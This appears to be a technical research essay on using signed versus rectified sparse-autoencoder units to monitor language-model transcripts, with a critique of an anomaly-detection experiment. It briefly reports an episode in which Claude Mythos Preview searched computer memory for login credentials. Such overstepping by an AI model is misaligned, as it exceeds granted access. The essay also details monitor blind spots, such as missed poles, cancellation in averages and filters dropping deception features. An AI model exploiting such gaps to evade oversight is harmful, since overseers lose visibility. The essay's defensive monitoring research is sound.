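Most SAE activations are exactly zero, so they do not follow a Gaussian distribution. At the sparsity used in the earlier comparisons, the average unit is active on about 0.4% of tokens. Its 99th percentile over tokens is therefore zero, and an alarm that fires on any nonzero activation would stay within the 1% limit. The size of the activation starts to matter when a monitor takes the maximum over a transcript. If activations were independent across tokens, 98% of 1,000-token transcripts would contain at least one nonzero activation. Real activations cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but a threshold on the maximum still has to separate strong activations from weak ones.

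As in the Gaussian example, adding a second alarm at the 99th percentile for the other pole could double this kind of monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. Setting each alarm at the 99.5th percentile for its pole keeps the total at or below 1%.

An SAE's own dead zone can act as a threshold, and readings near its edge are then sensitive to small changes in the input. Wieciech and colleagues found that the gate value of a signed gated unit came within 0.05 standard deviations of such an edge on an average of 0.02% to 0.06% of tokens, depending on the site. This is equivalent to 6% to 16% of the number of tokens on which an average unit is active. A reading near an edge is unlikely to switch poles, because it would have to cross the whole dead zone. A brief false alarm or a missed alarm is more likely.

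### Summarising a transcript

A transcript may have thousands of tokens, so a monitor usually reduces each unit's readings to one or two numbers. The safest summary differs between the two designs. The table below uses invented transcripts of ten tokens each, and any token not mentioned has a reading of zero. Values for the pair are listed with "too high" first and "too low" second.

| Readings on the pressure axis | Signed unit, mean | Signed unit, maximum | Pair, means | Pair, maxima |
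|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One +3 and one −3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 3 |
| One +3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| One −3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0, 0.3 | 0, 3 |

The mean of the signed unit is the same for the first two transcripts because +3 and −3 cancel. The maximum avoids this cancellation but misses low pressure, so it is the same for the first and last transcripts. The pair of rectified units distinguishes all four cases with either the mean or the maximum, much as neurons preserve more information when they rectify their inputs before pooling them.

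A monitor needs only a small change to track a signed unit as well as it tracks a pair of rectified units. It can record the minimum as well as the maximum, or average the positive and negative values separately. But someone may apply software written for rectified units, such as a monitor that takes the maximum, to a signed dictionary without making this change. The monitor would then never respond to one side of each unit, and no error message would appear.

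If the monitor averages the activation vectors before encoding, the +3 and −3 cancel, and even a split pair outputs zero for both poles. A developer might keep only the average vector for each transcript to save storage, but nobody could recover the two events from it.

Signed averages are useful for detecting a slow drift in one direction. Suppose a reading has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rises by only 0.5 for 100 tokens. The average of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shift is 5 standard deviations. Counting the tokens above a threshold of 2 is less effective, because the expected count rises from 2.3 to 6.7, which is about 3 standard deviations. A monitor for this kind of drift should average the scores before any dead zone removes the small values. A split pair without a dead zone can do this too, by subtracting one member's average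 from the other's.

### Splitting and merging after training

Splitting a signed unit into two one-sided detectors after training is easy, because the sign of each activation shows which detector it belongs to. Combining two rectified units into one signed unit is harder, because the members of a pair have unrelated positions in the dictionary. Someone has to find each unit's match, usually by looking for the decoder direction with the most negative cosine similarity to its own.

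That search can fail if the partner unit is dead or if the dictionary splits one pole among several units, such as one for soft tyres and another for low blood pressure. Even the best match may be poor, as it probably was for the near-antipodal pairs in the test that pushed units up and down.

Even two units that represent opposite sides of the same direction may use different scales. Suppose the "too high" unit is a ReLU with a bias of −0.5, and the "too low" unit has a bias of −0.2. Coordinates of +1.5 and −1.5 then produce activations of 1.0 and 1.3, so subtracting one from the other over a balanced transcript would suggest slightly low pressure. The builder can correct this by measuring each unit's scale on examples of known strength. Signed gated units need less correction. Wieciech and colleagues found that the median calibration slopes for the two sides agreed to within 0.05 at every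 site, so equal activations generally represent equal shifts.

Many monitors never need to merge a pair. An alarm for abnormal pressure can go off when either unit crosses its own threshold. Only tasks such as tracking a signed average or steering along the whole axis require merging.

Although a signed unit is easy to split, it is less sensitive than two separate units when its two features are not exactly opposite, because both sides read along the same compromise direction. According to the formula of Wieciech and colleagues, when the features have cosine similarity c, sharing a direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of each feature's squared length, so the reading keeps √((1 − c)/2) of its full strength.

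The effect on an alarm follows from the same Gaussian example, with thresholds of ±2.58 and a feature that would shift its own dedicated unit by 3:

- If the features are exact opposites, the signed unit also reads 3 and catches 66% of events.
- If c is −0.8, it reads 2.85 and catches 61%.
- If the features are unrelated and at right angles, it reads 2.12 and catches 32%.

These figures assume equal noise in every direction and an encoder that reads along the decoder direction. Under the same assumptions, two rectified units would catch 66% in all three cases. Sharing a signed unit has little effect on detection when the features are near-opposites, but halves it when they are unrelated. The builder may never notice this loss, because the unit still activates for strong examples of both features.

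### A label for each side

An alarm based on a signed unit's absolute value is appropriate if both sides represent abnormal values of one quantity, but ambiguous if the sides are unrelated, as in most of the signed units that Wieciech and colleagues audited.

For example, suppose the positive side of a unit responds to attempts to bypass security, which occur in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, and the negative side responds to recipes, which occur in 9 of every 1,000. An alarm based on the activation's absolute value would go off ten times per 1,000 transcripts, nine of them for recipes. A reviewer who sees the sign can discard those nine immediately. A single alarm rate for the unit would hide this mix, so a rise in recipes could look like a rise in bypass attempts.

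Each side therefore needs its own label and threshold. Often only one side will have a usable label, since the judges in the audit could interpret both sides of only a minority of units. In that case, it makes sense to monitor only the labeled side. The signed unit then works as a rectified one, although its direction may still be a compromise between the two sides.

Labelling both sides of signed units need not double the number of labels. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, about 28% of the 16,384 signed units in the half-width dictionary were active often enough on both sides to pass the usage test. If those units need two labels each and the rest need one, the total is about 21,000. A rectified dictionary of twice the width would need 32,768 labels if every unit were alive.

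Tools that pass units to an AI investigator need to keep the sign too. In *AuditBench* (2026), which compares methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models, one version of the investigator receives SAE units with written explanations. The researchers ran the target model on 50 prompts and kept the 50 units with the largest activations at each token. A language model then removed units whose explanations described low-level or syntactic patterns.

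With a signed dictionary, ranking units by signed value would drop every strongly negative one. Ranking by absolute value would keep them, but the filter could still discard some of them wrongly. If one side of a unit responded to commas and the other to deception, but the unit's only label was about commas, the filter would discard it even when the deception side was active. The filter should use the label for the side that is active on the current token.

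An audit tool may show more than a label. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* gives investigators descriptions, examples of activating text, decoder information and intervention results. A signed unit should have two sets of descriptions and examples, one for each sign. Both signs share a decoder direction, but investigators need to know which way it points.

Even a correct label on the correct side does not show what the model is about to do. In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a unit for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic strongly amplified that unit, the model often refused to continue the search. High activation can accompany either a dangerous action or recognition of the danger, so an alarm is a reason to read the transcript but does not establish that the model acted dangerously.

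### The anomaly-detection test

Wieciech and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two designs as monitors, using artificial data. They simulated 1,024 sensors whose normal readings were Gaussian noise, and trained SAEs with fewer units than sensors. To create anomalies, they shifted the readings in a chosen direction or its opposite, and measured how often each SAE detected the shift and correctly reported its direction.

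For the signed gated SAE, the detector worked in four steps:

1. Compute each unit's gate value, subtract its mean on normal data, and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Measure how far the result lies beyond an upper threshold and, separately, beyond a lower one. The 99th percentile on normal data is one possible threshold for each side.
3. Combine the upper excesses of all the units into a "high" score and the lower excesses into a "low" score, for example by taking the maximum.
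4. Set a threshold for each score that gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on normal data.

In the main version, the anomalies were shifts along 128 directions from a reference signed SAE trained on the same normal data. Wieciech and colleagues chose the directions whose gate values varied most and scaled each shift to move its gate by about the same amount. Recall in the table is the share of anomalies that the signed SAE detected on the correct side.

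| Units | How the detector combined units | Recall, high side | Recall, low side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Maximum | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 256 | Maximum | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 512 | Maximum | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 512 | Sum of the four largest | 0.971 | 0.970 |

The rectified SAEs' recall was close to the false-alarm rate, so they did hardly better than chance. Wieciech and colleagues attribute this to the SAEs' one-sided signals and to the difficulty of representing both sides with a limited number of units.

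The signed SAE lost its advantage when the directions were random or were the principal components of the normal data (the directions in which it varies most). Every SAE then had a recall of about 1% to 2%. Giving the rectified SAEs twice as many units did not help. All the designs also failed when the anomaly affected a single sensor, even when the sensors had slightly different variances.

The choice of directions alone can explain most of this pattern. If normal data vary equally in all directions, an SAE's directions depend largely on chance. The SAE is sensitive to changes along those directions but barely responds to changes along most others.

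A worked example with 512 directions at right angles shows the size of the effect. When the detector takes the maximum over 512 noisy units, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations. An anomaly of 7 standard deviations exactly along one unit's direction crosses that threshold 99.8% of the time. If an anomaly of the same size instead lies along a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, its cosine similarity is typically about 1/32 with any given unit and about 0.1 with the best-aligned one. That unit then shifts by only about 0.7 standard deviations, and the overall alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%. These figures are close to the measured recall in both cases, although the example does not specify whether the units are signed.

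Taking the directions from a signed SAE therefore gives the signed design an advantage unrelated to signs. Wieciech and colleagues do not say whether the SAE they tested was also the reference. If it was, the test measured whether an SAE can detect large shifts along its own directions, and a recall near 1 is almost guaranteed. If it was a separate SAE, the two must have learned very similar directions, which would be surprising for data with so little structure.

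The rectified SAEs performed at chance on shifts to both sides, which suggests that they had no units pointing along the chosen directions. One-sided units do not seem to explain this result, because a rectified unit pointing along an anomaly's direction would catch most shifts to the high side and almost none to the low side.

The scoring rules may have added to the difference. Wieciech and colleagues let each rectified unit count as evidence for only one side, which they chose from its decoder direction, for example by the sign of the largest entry. Under this rule, a unit's scores before rectification can't be used as a two-sided signal. The rule makes sense for testing what the activations themselves convey, but a real monitor could save those scores.

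The test shows that a signed unit with two thresholds can detect which way its direction has shifted, with few false alarms. It also suggests that monitors should avoid adding up evidence from many units. In an earlier version that summed over all 512 units, the signed SAE's recall was lower, at about 0.67. That version also did not adjust the size of the shifts, so summing may not explain the whole difference.

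A fairer comparison would take half the directions from a signed SAE and half from a rectified one, then test newly trained SAEs of both designs on all of them. Data with real structure would be better still. Researchers could plant known two-sided and one-sided features, train both designs without reference to the anomalies, and measure recall separately for each pole. For language models, they could use labelled transcripts of behaviours such as reward hacking, with a supervised probe as a baseline.
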